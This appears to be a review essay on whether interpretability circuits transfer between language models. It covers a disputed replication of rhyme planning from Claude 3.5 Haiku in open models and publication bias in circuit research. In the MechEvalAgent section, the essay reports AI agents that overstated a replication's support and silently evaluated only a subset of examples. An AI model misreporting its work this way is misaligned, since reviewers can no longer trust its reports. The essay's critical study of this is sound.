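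| IOI, Llama | Names; letters | 14.2 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 0.38 |
| IOI, Qwen | Names; letters | 7.8 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 0.39 |
| IOI, Llama | Three people; extra mention | 6.4 | 24.2 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| Boxes, Llama | First item; eighth item | 39.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 | 0.45 |
| Boxes, Qwen | Third item; eighth item | 53.8 | 12.1 | 5.8 | 0.46 |
| Boxes, Qwen | Fourth item; eighth item | 30.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.48 |

Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's data overlap by 0.58, while random sets of edges of the same size overlap by 0.026. The failing pairs therefore share many edges. Overlap also didn't distinguish pairs that transferred one way (median 0.55) from pairs that transferred both ways (median 0.54).

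Rai, Geva and Yao treat failure in both directions as their best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for variants of one task. The change from names to letters is the most convincing case because the match failed in all three models. However, that change affected more than the vocabulary. The prompts with letters read "Person X and Person Y … Person X gave a drink to Person", so a model could find the candidates by looking at what followed "Person" earlier. Some of the other failures are marginal. For example, the circuit for the eighth box item fell short on the fourth by 5.9 points, against a floor of 5.3. That floor is probably too low, because it leaves out variation from repeating the search.

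The test can also be too lenient because it only penalises circuits that score below the native one. In Qwen, the circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, where the native circuit scored 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer even though the circuit nearly doubles the model's normal effect. Measuring each circuit's distance from 1 would catch such cases.

A circuit found on mixed prompts can hide differences between the circuits for each task. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks reached 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It shared 28% of its edges with both separate circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the box circuit. High faithfulness on mixed prompts in two models therefore does not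 show that either model has a single mechanism to compare.

As a partial solution, Rai, Geva and Yao grouped prompts by which edges mattered for each one before searching for circuits. This largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that failed both ways. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

### Using the two-way test on two models

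Researchers could use the same test on two models after pairing their heads by role. They would find a native circuit in each model with the same search, prompts and counterfactuals, then translate each circuit into the other model:

shortfall in target = target's native circuit − translated source circuit

shortfall in source = source's native circuit − translated target circuit

The terms on the right are faithfulness scores in the model named on the left. To estimate the noise floor, researchers should repeat the whole search on different samples of prompts and measure how far one circuit falls short of another for the same variant and model. Shortfalls between variants within one model would help put shortfalls between models in proportion. For example, a shortfall of 10 points between two models on ordinary names would be smaller than the shortfalls of 12.7 to 27 points between names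 and letters in GPT-2 small.

Translating circuits in both directions can reveal differences that a one-way test misses. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, so those heads would drop out when researchers translate the GPT-2 small circuit into it, perhaps without any loss. Translating the Pythia-160M circuit into GPT-2 small would produce a circuit without duplicate-token heads, and that circuit might fall short. If the translation worked only from GPT-2 small to Pythia-160M, that would suggest that the two mechanisms overlap but that GPT-2 small's has an extra part.

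The test would miss some important differences, mainly because a translated circuit uses the target model's weights. It checks whether researchers have picked the right heads in that model, but not whether those heads do the same thing as their counterparts. Copy-suppression heads help Pythia and hurt GPT-2 small, yet a circuit that includes them could be faithful in both models. Name movers could likewise respond to different signals in each model without making the circuit less faithful. To detect such differences, researchers would need to change one variable at a time and check that the heads respond the same way in both models.

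Both circuits could also pass the two-way test while leaving out the same backup heads, or the same components that become active when the object in the prompt is a kiss. Repeating the test on altered prompts would help, but only with changes someone has thought to try.

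## A disputed replication: rhyme planning from Claude 3.5 Haiku to open models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a mechanism by which Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Several research groups have since looked for this mechanism in open models. One group concluded that this kind of planning is universal, while another found its central step in only one of 14 models. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions, because the groups tested different parts of the original claim.

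### Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that led up to it.

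To find out, they used a cross-layer transcoder. This is a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks from a large set of features, few of which are active on any one token. Each feature has an encoder, which reads the residual stream at one layer and sets how active the feature is. It also has decoder vectors, which specify what the feature writes at that layer and later ones. Many features respond to a single word or idea, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, but it didn't replace the attention heads, so it can't be used to explain why a head attends where it does.

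Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both and added a feature for "green" from another poem, at one token position at a time. This affected the last word only at the newline. Interventions there also changed the middle of the line. With "rabbit" suppressed, for example, the model dropped the comparison "like a" and wrote a transition that suited "habit".

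The test of different positions used one poem. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. This figure counts lines that ended in the chosen word whether or not they rhymed, since the published successes include lines that end in "green" after a first line ending in "light". Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the transcoder had missed such features in the other poems or the model does not always plan.

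### Three claims in one result

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, split the finding into three claims that researchers can test separately:

1. The intervention works at only one position in the text.
2. That position is the newline before the line, several words ahead of the rhyme.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation, because an intervention just before the last word could change that word even if the model had not planned it. The result is evidence of planning because of the second and third claims.

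Jacopin tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Most prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth stopped at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about", added a feature for "around", and measured the probability that "around" would come next. He tested this intervention at every position in the prompt and at eight strengths.

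| Model | Transcoder | Rhyme | Probability before | Highest probability | Increase | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426K features | -out | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.48 | 9,974,880× | Behavioural |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524K features | -ee | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 | 806,260× | Behavioural |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16K per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 33,860× | Marginal |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20K per layer | -teen | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 157× | Logit-only |
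| Qwen3-1.7B | 20K per layer | -teen | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 16× | Logit-only |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20K per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4× | Logit-only |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20K per layer | -ation | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8× | Logit-only |

The tiers depend on the probability the injected word reaches. An effect is behavioural at 0.1 or more, marginal from 0.001 to 0.1, and logit-only below 0.001. The tiers are needed because the starting probabilities are so small that even a 33,860-fold increase can leave a word with less than a 1% chance of appearing. Only the first two combinations had an effect large enough to change the generated text.

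All seven combinations had a single effective position, as the first claim predicts. But in six, that position was the final token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and in the seventh it was one token earlier. In a larger set of 444 pairs of prompts and injected features, Jacopin counted an effect as detectable if it was more than ten times the typical level across positions. All 247 detectable effects peaked at the final token. By the same threshold, the last two rows of the table have no detectable effect, so the first claim would hold in five of the seven combinations.

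### What random features do

A peak at the final token may be weak evidence about rhyme, because anything added there directly affects the prediction of the next word. Jacopin checked this in the three combinations with the largest effects by replacing the injected feature with each of ten random ones in turn. The probability of the word that the random feature promotes peaked at the final token for all ten features in Gemma, nine in Llama and six in Qwen.

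The size of the effect did depend on the feature. The best random feature raised its own word to a probability of 0.0000036 in Gemma and 0.003 in Llama, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 for the rhyme features. In Qwen, the rhyme feature's advantage was only fourfold, and Jacopin did not count it as specific. The controls therefore support the claim that the chosen features have a real effect in Gemma and Llama, but they make the location of the effect's peak much less significant.

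In all seven combinations, the suppressed and injected features were inactive at the final token until Jacopin intervened. Suppressing an inactive feature only pushes the model's activations opposite to the feature's direction, because there is no activity to remove. In Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features the model was using.

### Searching for the plan at the newline

The second claim failed in all seven combinations. In Gemma, the intervention raised the probability of "around" to 0.46 at the final token but left it at its starting level of about 0.00000005 at every newline.

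To test the third claim, Jacopin checked every active feature at the newlines and counted those whose decoders promote the coming rhyme. Gemma had none, compared with 0.28% of active features at ordinary mid-line tokens. The paper's figures show a slightly higher rate at the newline than mid-line in three of the Qwen combinations (the largest difference was 0.76% compared with 0.69%), although Jacopin states that this never happened. The differences are too small to suggest a plan, and the count covers only one prompt per combination.

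A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model little to plan, so Jacopin also had the models write the whole last line while steering them at the newline before it. In Gemma, "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the lines usually kept the poem's original rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out". Steering raised the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme from 21 to 38, but some of these just repeated "around". When Jacopin excluded lines in which "around" appeared before the end, the count fell from 20 without steering to 4 with it.

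Unlike the earlier tests, the last one did not depend on the transcoder or on how Jacopin chose features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each poem, and copied the whole residual stream at the newline, in every layer, from one poem into the other. Gemma 2 2B then wrote the fourth line. It used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.12). Without the patch, the model rhymed with its own poem in 357 lines. If the newline had carried the rhyme, the patch should have produced the other poem's rhyme about that often.

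The newline's activations differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme. This is the strongest evidence against a plan at the newline, but it comes from one model, because Llama rhymed too rarely on these poems to be tested.

Jacopin concludes that the work reproduced the shape of the original figure but "not its mechanism", and calls this a limit on where the finding holds, not a refutation. Yet Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), had described the same peak in Gemma and Llama as a replication of Anthropic's planning site. A note added in July 2026 limits that claim to the existence of a single effective position. It also corrects a coding error that had made rhyme features appear active at the final token, when their activations there were zero.

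### Other searches for rhyme planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already tried the carrot prompt on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which produced the line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a future word and if suppressing it early changed both that word and the words leading up to it. No feature met these criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step, which suggests improvisation.

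In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words before that one. Their best evidence for both comes from a much shorter task than rhyming. When the 14-billion-parameter model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" help it choose "an" over "a". Smaller models had weaker versions of this mechanism.

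The results for couplets were different. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed rhyme features at the end of the first line and added features for a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the new words leading up to the rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did. They describe a circuit in which the model starts the second line with little planning and looks back for the rhyme near the end. Jacopin cites this paper as reproducing rhyme planning, which overstates its results for couplets.

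Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged activations over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token while the model wrote the next line. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. At the newline, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

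The paper calls implicit planning universal, but changing the activations at the last word of the first line is close to changing the prompt. A model that looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme would respond in the same way. The paper's evidence for backward planning is more relevant. When the models were given only the second line without its final word, they restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second line must contain some preparation for it. Part of this could come from subject matter, since a line about evening is likely to end in "night" or "light" whether or not the model planned a rhyme.

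Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions directly in 14 models. They patched activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, at all layers of one token, and measured how often the model adopted that rhyme:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0% |
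| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large. In Gemma-3-27B, the effect moves from the last word to the newline at around layer 30. Five attention heads carry most of it, and patching the path through them produced the other rhyme 57% of the time.

Ma and Rui could also predict the upcoming rhyme from activations at the newline in the largest Qwen and Llama models, even though patching there had almost no effect. Finding information about a rhyme at the newline therefore doesn't establish the third claim in the sense that matters for planning.

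### Failed instrument or missing mechanism

The best way to tell a missing mechanism from a failed method is to show that the method works where the mechanism exists. Ma and Rui do this with patching, which has a strong effect at the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Their patching also changes the rhyme in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B when applied to the last word, so its failure at the newline is good evidence that these two models don't rely on that position.

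Jacopin's results with transcoder features are weaker evidence of absence. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a word the model had written. Jacopin lacked the tools to do this with the open transcoders, so he searched for features whose decoders promote rhyming words. That search favours features that make the model say a word immediately, which would explain why "around" kept appearing at the start of the line. The choice of feature also matters a great deal. In Qwen3-0.6B, replacing one injected feature with another changed the increase from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold.

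Transcoder quality is harder to assess. Jacopin attributes the differences in effect size to the transcoders and not the models. But the Gemma and Llama transcoders come from one developer and the Qwen transcoders from another, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the transcoders from that of the models. In a joint post with researchers from other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that transcoders often leave too much of a model's computation unexplained to trace the important circuits. They also report that per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, recovered an intermediate "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin" in Gemma 2 2B, as in Haiku. Transcoders can therefore find some of Haiku's mechanisms in this model. The failed newline patch used no features, so neither poor transcoders nor poor feature selection can explain it.

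Model size explains part of the pattern. Jacopin assumes Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than the models in the stress test, although Anthropic has not published its size. Within Gemma 3, the newline starts to matter somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters. But size cannot be the only cause, because the newline does not matter in Llama-3.1-70B and, according to Maar and colleagues, does matter in Gemma2 9B.

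The tokenizer is another possible explanation. Qwen and Llama combine the comma and the newline into one token, whereas Gemma separates them. But Gemma-3-12B also separates them and does not use the newline, so having a separate newline token cannot be sufficient either.

Most of the open models probably use a different mechanism, in which they keep reading the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead of moving it to the newline. Size and training may both affect which mechanism a model learns.

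### How the three standards would rule

A structural match requires a connection that passes through the newline. The models Jacopin tested lack one, as do 13 of the 14 that Ma and Rui tested. Gemma-3-27B has one, but it can't be fully compared with Haiku because Lindsey and colleagues described features but not attention heads, and Ma and Rui identified only heads. Together, the two studies support at most a match in the route from the first line to the rhyme.

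To meet the functional standard, the newline must hold a plan that controls how the line ends. The peak at the final token, however large, does not meet this standard because it has a different role. Gemma-3-27B comes closest. Patching its newline changes the rhyme, and Maar and colleagues found that steering there also changes the words leading up to the rhyme. The replication is still partial, because these tests show only that the newline holds a rhyme sound, whereas in Haiku it held particular words, such as "rabbit". The missing test is whether adding a feature for one word at the newline makes the model write a line that ends in that word.

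Whether the algorithm counts as replicated again depends on how specifically it is described. "Take the sound from the first line and end the second with it" fits nearly every model that can rhyme, including one that improvises. "Take the sound, then write a line that leads up to it" has some support across the 23 models Maar and colleagues tested, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of it in Qwen3. "Choose a word, then write a line that leads up to it" is the description that matches the evidence from Haiku, but none of these studies establishes it for couplets in an open model.

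## Whether published successes show how often circuits transfer

Counting published successes would probably overstate how often circuits transfer. Most published ports, or attempts to find a known circuit in another model, cover only a few models, and readers seldom learn which others the researchers tried. Researchers may leave failed ports unpublished, drop models that can't do the task or that break their software, rerun only some of the original tests, or decide what counts as a match after seeing the results. Ma and Rui give an unusually clear tally in their search for rhyme planning, reporting results for 14 models, including the 13 that made almost no use of the newline.

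### Failed ports that nobody publishes

Suppose researchers attempt ten ports and four succeed. If they publish 90% of their successes and 20% of their failures, readers can expect to see 3.6 successes and 1.2 failures. The published success rate is 3.6/4.8, or 75%, although the true rate is 40%. In general:

published odds of success = true odds × (share of successes published / share of failures published)

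In the example, the true odds are 4 to 6 and the ratio is 4.5, which gives published odds of 3 to 1. Without knowing the ratio, nobody can work back from the published rate to the true one:

| Share of successes published / share of failures published | True success rate if the published rate is 75% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 4.5 | 40% |
| 9 | 25% |

No one seems to have counted how many attempts to transfer a circuit to another model were made and how many were published, so the share that gets published is unknown. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list cherry-picking among the field's pitfalls. They also say that many negative results and replications exist only in forum threads, chat servers and private messages, but they give no figures.

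Medical researchers can measure how selective publication affects success rates because drug trials are often registered before they are run. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) describes 105 registered antidepressant trials, of which 53 had positive results and 52 did not. Researchers published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the negative ones, so 68% of the published trials were positive, compared with 50% of all the registered trials. Ten of the published negative trials were reported as positive because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one, which raised the positive share to 81%. These percentages may not apply to circuits, but they show how unpublished failures and selective reporting can together inflate the apparent success rate.

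Publication bias could also make the published success rate too low. A failure to reproduce a famous result can attract more interest than another confirmation, so researchers may be more likely to publish failures than successes. Several of the rhyme-planning reports describe such failures.

The rate of published successes also depends on which circuits researchers choose to port. Earlier experiments had identified seven attention heads as ways to control a vision-language model. When *AROMA* (2026) retested them, six met a criterion set in advance and the seventh performed at about chance. *AROMA* warns against reading this as a success rate for all 256 heads of that type, because the seven had already passed a screening. Researchers similarly tend to port circuits that are already well understood, such as IOI and induction, so even a complete count of ports would be weak evidence of how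 often circuits in general transfer.

### Models that drop out before the test

Excluding models that can't do indirect object identification (IOI) is reasonable, because they have no working IOI circuit to compare, but the success rate then applies only to models that can do the task. Filtering the prompts narrows the claim further. When Venkatesh compared Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, one factual recall test tested each model only on facts it answered correctly, and the two families received different prompt formats. These choices make the comparison workable but may remove the cases in which the models differ most. Venkatesh partly addressed this with a second test that used only facts that every model in a family answered correctly.

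Software failures are more worrying. In Mahale's study of GPT-2 small, one of the seven search objectives crashed in all 220 of its runs because of a library error. Researchers usually build their tools around a few familiar architectures, so the models lost to crashes are probably the ones least like the source. The success rate among the remaining models would then be too high, whereas random crashes would only make the estimate less precise.

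A model can also drop out of a study for reasons unrelated to its abilities. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) examines whether language models can predict a small network's behaviour from its weights. gpt-oss-20b failed the entry test because on 51 of 72 prompts it reached the output length limit before giving an answer. This failure doesn't show that the model lacked the ability being tested.

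Reporting the models that couldn't be tested lets readers see how much they could change the success rate. Suppose researchers look for a circuit in ten models, of which four match, two fail and four can't be tested. The success rate is 67% among the six tested models, but could be anywhere from 40% to 80% among all ten.

### Repeating only some of the tests

A circuit is more likely to pass a replication if researchers leave out the hardest of the original tests. Saanum and colleagues' replication in four more models, for example, omitted the experiment that came closest to testing a single connection. Such a replication supports a narrower claim than the original, but readers can't tell that from the word "replicated" alone.

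Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, give some evidence that conclusions can go beyond what the tests support. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI reviewer that reads a study's report and reruns its code, and applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were AI agents' replications of published work, ten were AI agents' studies of open questions, and ten were human-written code repositories.

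One agent reported that its replication "strongly supports" the IOI circuit. But the circuit alone had kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that such agents may be repeating conclusions memorised from the literature. Another agent, replicating a study of how a model predicts acronyms, scored its circuit on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset, so in this case the shortcut made the result look worse.

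MechEvalAgent judged that 23% of the 30 outputs did not sufficiently justify their conclusions. This is not an error rate for published ports, since most of the outputs came from AI agents and the sample did not represent the literature. Only one human expert, an author of the study, checked each output. MechEvalAgent was also sometimes too lenient. When testing whether a finding generalised, it sometimes checked only whether the function of a model's early layers carried over to a new model, which the human experts considered insufficient.

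### Choosing the criterion afterwards

Researchers can judge a port by node overlap, edge overlap, faithfulness, the roles of heads or the results of interchange interventions. Suppose two models don't share a circuit, but each of these five criteria has a 10% chance of suggesting that they do. If the criteria are independent and passing any one is enough, the chance of a false match is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

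The criteria are probably not fully independent, since the same pairing of heads can affect several of them. If all five always agreed, the chance of at least one false match would stay at 10%, and it can never exceed 50%. Researchers who want to keep all five options could make each criterion stricter. With a 2% chance of a false match on each, the total is just under 10%.

Mahale's study shows that the description of a circuit can depend on the researcher's choice of analysis settings, even within one model. Its descriptions, which combine a circuit's size with the layers mainly involved, fell into nine classes. Two randomly chosen combinations of defensible settings gave different descriptions for the same model 73.2% of the time. A mismatch between descriptions from two models is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the models differ.

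The same freedom makes it easy to find a match for either of two competing descriptions. The most common description accounts for 41.1% of the circuits, so a researcher who tried five of the combinations that produced a circuit would find it at least once with probability 1 − 0.589⁵, or 93%. The probability would be 81% for its main rival, which points to the late layers instead of the early ones.

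Researchers could reduce this disagreement most by agreeing on a circuit size, which would bring it down to about 27%. Agreeing only on the evaluation metric would leave it at 59.4%.

Discarded results also affect the picture. Mahale's rule for choosing a circuit's size required a minimum score, and 52.3% of the combinations produced no circuit that reached it. The share depended heavily on the metric:

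| Metric | Combinations kept | Combinations discarded | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (harm from removing the circuit) | 3,947 | 13 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 2,493 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 2,690 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency (performance of the circuit alone) | 877 | 3,083 | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining circuits instead of the planned 25%. A researcher who used this metric on a new model would almost always have a circuit to report, while one who used sufficiency would usually have none. If both published only the circuits they found, readers could not tell how much of the difference in their results came from the metric.

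### Comparing with networks that have nothing to find

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. Its title refers to a similar problem in a brain-imaging study, in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the researchers tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

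It recommends running the whole method on randomised networks and calculating how often they score as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. In one example, classifiers trained on activations from BERT, an older language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative better than chance at every layer. However, the test could not distinguish them at any layer from classifiers trained on activations from 100 randomised versions of BERT.

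For a port, the comparison with random networks should include the search, the pairing rule and the scoring. If researchers report the best of five criteria, they should also take the best of the five for each random network, to account for the extra chances of a match. A fully random network is easy to beat because it can't do the task at all. A checkpoint from just before the target learned the task would be a harder comparison. These controls reduce false matches, but they don't show how many failed ports researchers left unpublished.

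### Why researchers also need freedom

Applying strict rules to all circuit research could do harm. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop auditing standards, but they think it benefited from starting without them. Someone looking for a circuit in an unfamiliar model may need to try several prompts and metrics before knowing what a sensible test would be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its framework. The need to explore is a good reason not to require a plan for every experiment, but it doesn't justify presenting the best result of a search as a planned test. Researchers can explore on one set of models and prompts, then test what they found on another.

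Another objection is that many failed ports are uninformative because the test itself may have broken, as Quirke's did in Llama. A large archive of such failures could make circuits seem less transferable than they are. *Where Cognition Lives* (2026), a study of a small artificial cognitive system, adopted a rule that would help, which was to report a negative result only if the method can detect a planted effect of the size that matters. It adopted the rule after a planted signal revealed that a probe was biased towards finding nothing.

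Fixed cut-offs can also reject real matches. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four bars for deciding whether an explanation fits a network, then applied them to copies of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. The copies had the same input and output weights but trained separately in between. McCann aligned each of four copies with the original as closely as possible:

| What had to match | Bar | Result for the four copies |
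|---|---|---|
| Outputs (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | Three passed; the fourth scored 0.00019 |
| Weights (largest mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Effects of removing components (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The bars for causal structure and for the importance of components used the same measurement here, so the last row covers both.

McCann argues that the copies compute the same function in rotated coordinates. As evidence, McCann uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of features. After a single rotation, an autoencoder trained on the original model rebuilt the copies' activations almost as well as the original's, explaining about 98% of the variance. If this shows that the copies share a mechanism, the cut-offs rejected a real match. But the autoencoder also explained 94 to 98% of the variance in random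 noise with a matching mean and covariance, so the result is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The low correlations may instead show that the copies divide the work differently. Gao and Gao's reader heads in Qwen are a clearer example of how a cut-off can reject a real match, since one above 60% would have ruled them out.

### Setting bars and plans in advance

The main advantage of setting a bar in advance is that researchers can't quietly lower it. McCann's explanation of the original network missed the bar for outputs by a factor of 1.74, and the paper reports this as a near-miss. A deliberately damaged version of the network had a divergence 977 times that of the real one, so reporting only "fail" would have hidden the difference between a small error and a serious one.

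But a fixed threshold gives little protection if researchers can change what they measure. McCann originally planned to use gradients to predict the effect of removing each component. In three of five networks, the predictions correlated negatively with the measured effects. McCann then switched to a method whose predictions are mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effects, apart from small numerical errors, and the correlation rose above 0.999. McCann calls this pass trivial in the paper, but a reader who saw only the threshold and the score would have been misled.

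A preregistered plan fixes more of the choices. Mahale committed to the settings, decision rules and thresholds before the main experiment, drafted an abstract for either outcome, and kept a dated list of deviations. One prediction was that the descriptions would disagree more often than the circuits' answers, by over 10 percentage points. The overall gap was 33 points, which counted as support. But the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten circuit sizes, and negative at five of those six. The plan prevented Mahale from switching to a more favourable measure, but could not ensure that the original one was sound. Mahale published the breakdown alongside the registered result, which let readers see the problem.

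Mahale has also registered a replication on Pythia-160M, specifying what would count as replication and what would count as refutation, but had not run it when the paper appeared. Because the plan is public, people can notice if the result is never published, which they can't do when an unregistered attempt to transfer a circuit fails and goes unpublished.

Plans can still change, as when Jiang and Zhang added their comparison with Pythia in a timestamped amendment before running it. They also repeated 102 of their experiments on a second dataset and then limited one finding to the first. Both steps improved the study, and the dates let readers separate predictions from later additions.

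Preregistration alone doesn't require anyone to publish. Registered reports do more to keep failures from going unpublished, because a journal accepts a study based on its question and methods and publishes it whatever the result. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends them for machine learning on the grounds that they increased the publication of null findings in psychology. They would suit ports well, since the source circuit, the target models and the tests are often known in advance. The platform that Lan and colleagues propose would be quicker and would accept partial and negative results too small for a paper, but it depends on researchers choosing to contribute.

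Any of these systems should record "failed" and "could not be tested" as different outcomes. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules models retain during pretraining, has a table that lists each registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable because the method or intervention did not work. It never counts an unscoreable result as a pass or a failure. A similar table for a port could list every model tried, including those that couldn't do the task and those the software couldn't load.

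### A rule about second model families

The website Mechanistic Validity has rules for judging claims about circuits. Its *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization* requires evidence from at least one other model family, so testing larger versions of GPT-2 is not enough. Researchers must also state how they decide that components match and how much matching they would expect by chance. Under a separate rule, they should name in advance a result that would count against their claim.

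The site's main pages name no author or institution, and there is no sign that journals or other researchers have adopted its rules, so the rules are best treated as an anonymous proposal. The project has not yet met its own rule. It calls its comparisons with Gemma-2B and Qwen-0.5B initial structural checks and has not completed the causal tests. Its account of earlier work is also unreliable. The page on the criterion says researchers have partially validated the IOI circuit across models, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* says nobody knows whether the circuit exists in GPT-2 Medium. Merullo and colleagues had already traced it there.

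The site accepts a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the directions in which heads write as one criterion for a match. A perfect match could fail this test unless researchers first align the two models' coordinates.

A bigger weakness of the rule is that one success in another family satisfies it, however many families researchers tried. If each unrelated family has a 10% chance of producing a false match, trying five gives a 41% chance of at least one false match. The site describes a success in a second family as a "publishable contribution", which gives researchers a reason to keep looking until they find one. The rule would be much stronger if it required them to report every family they tried and calculate the chance of a match across all of them.
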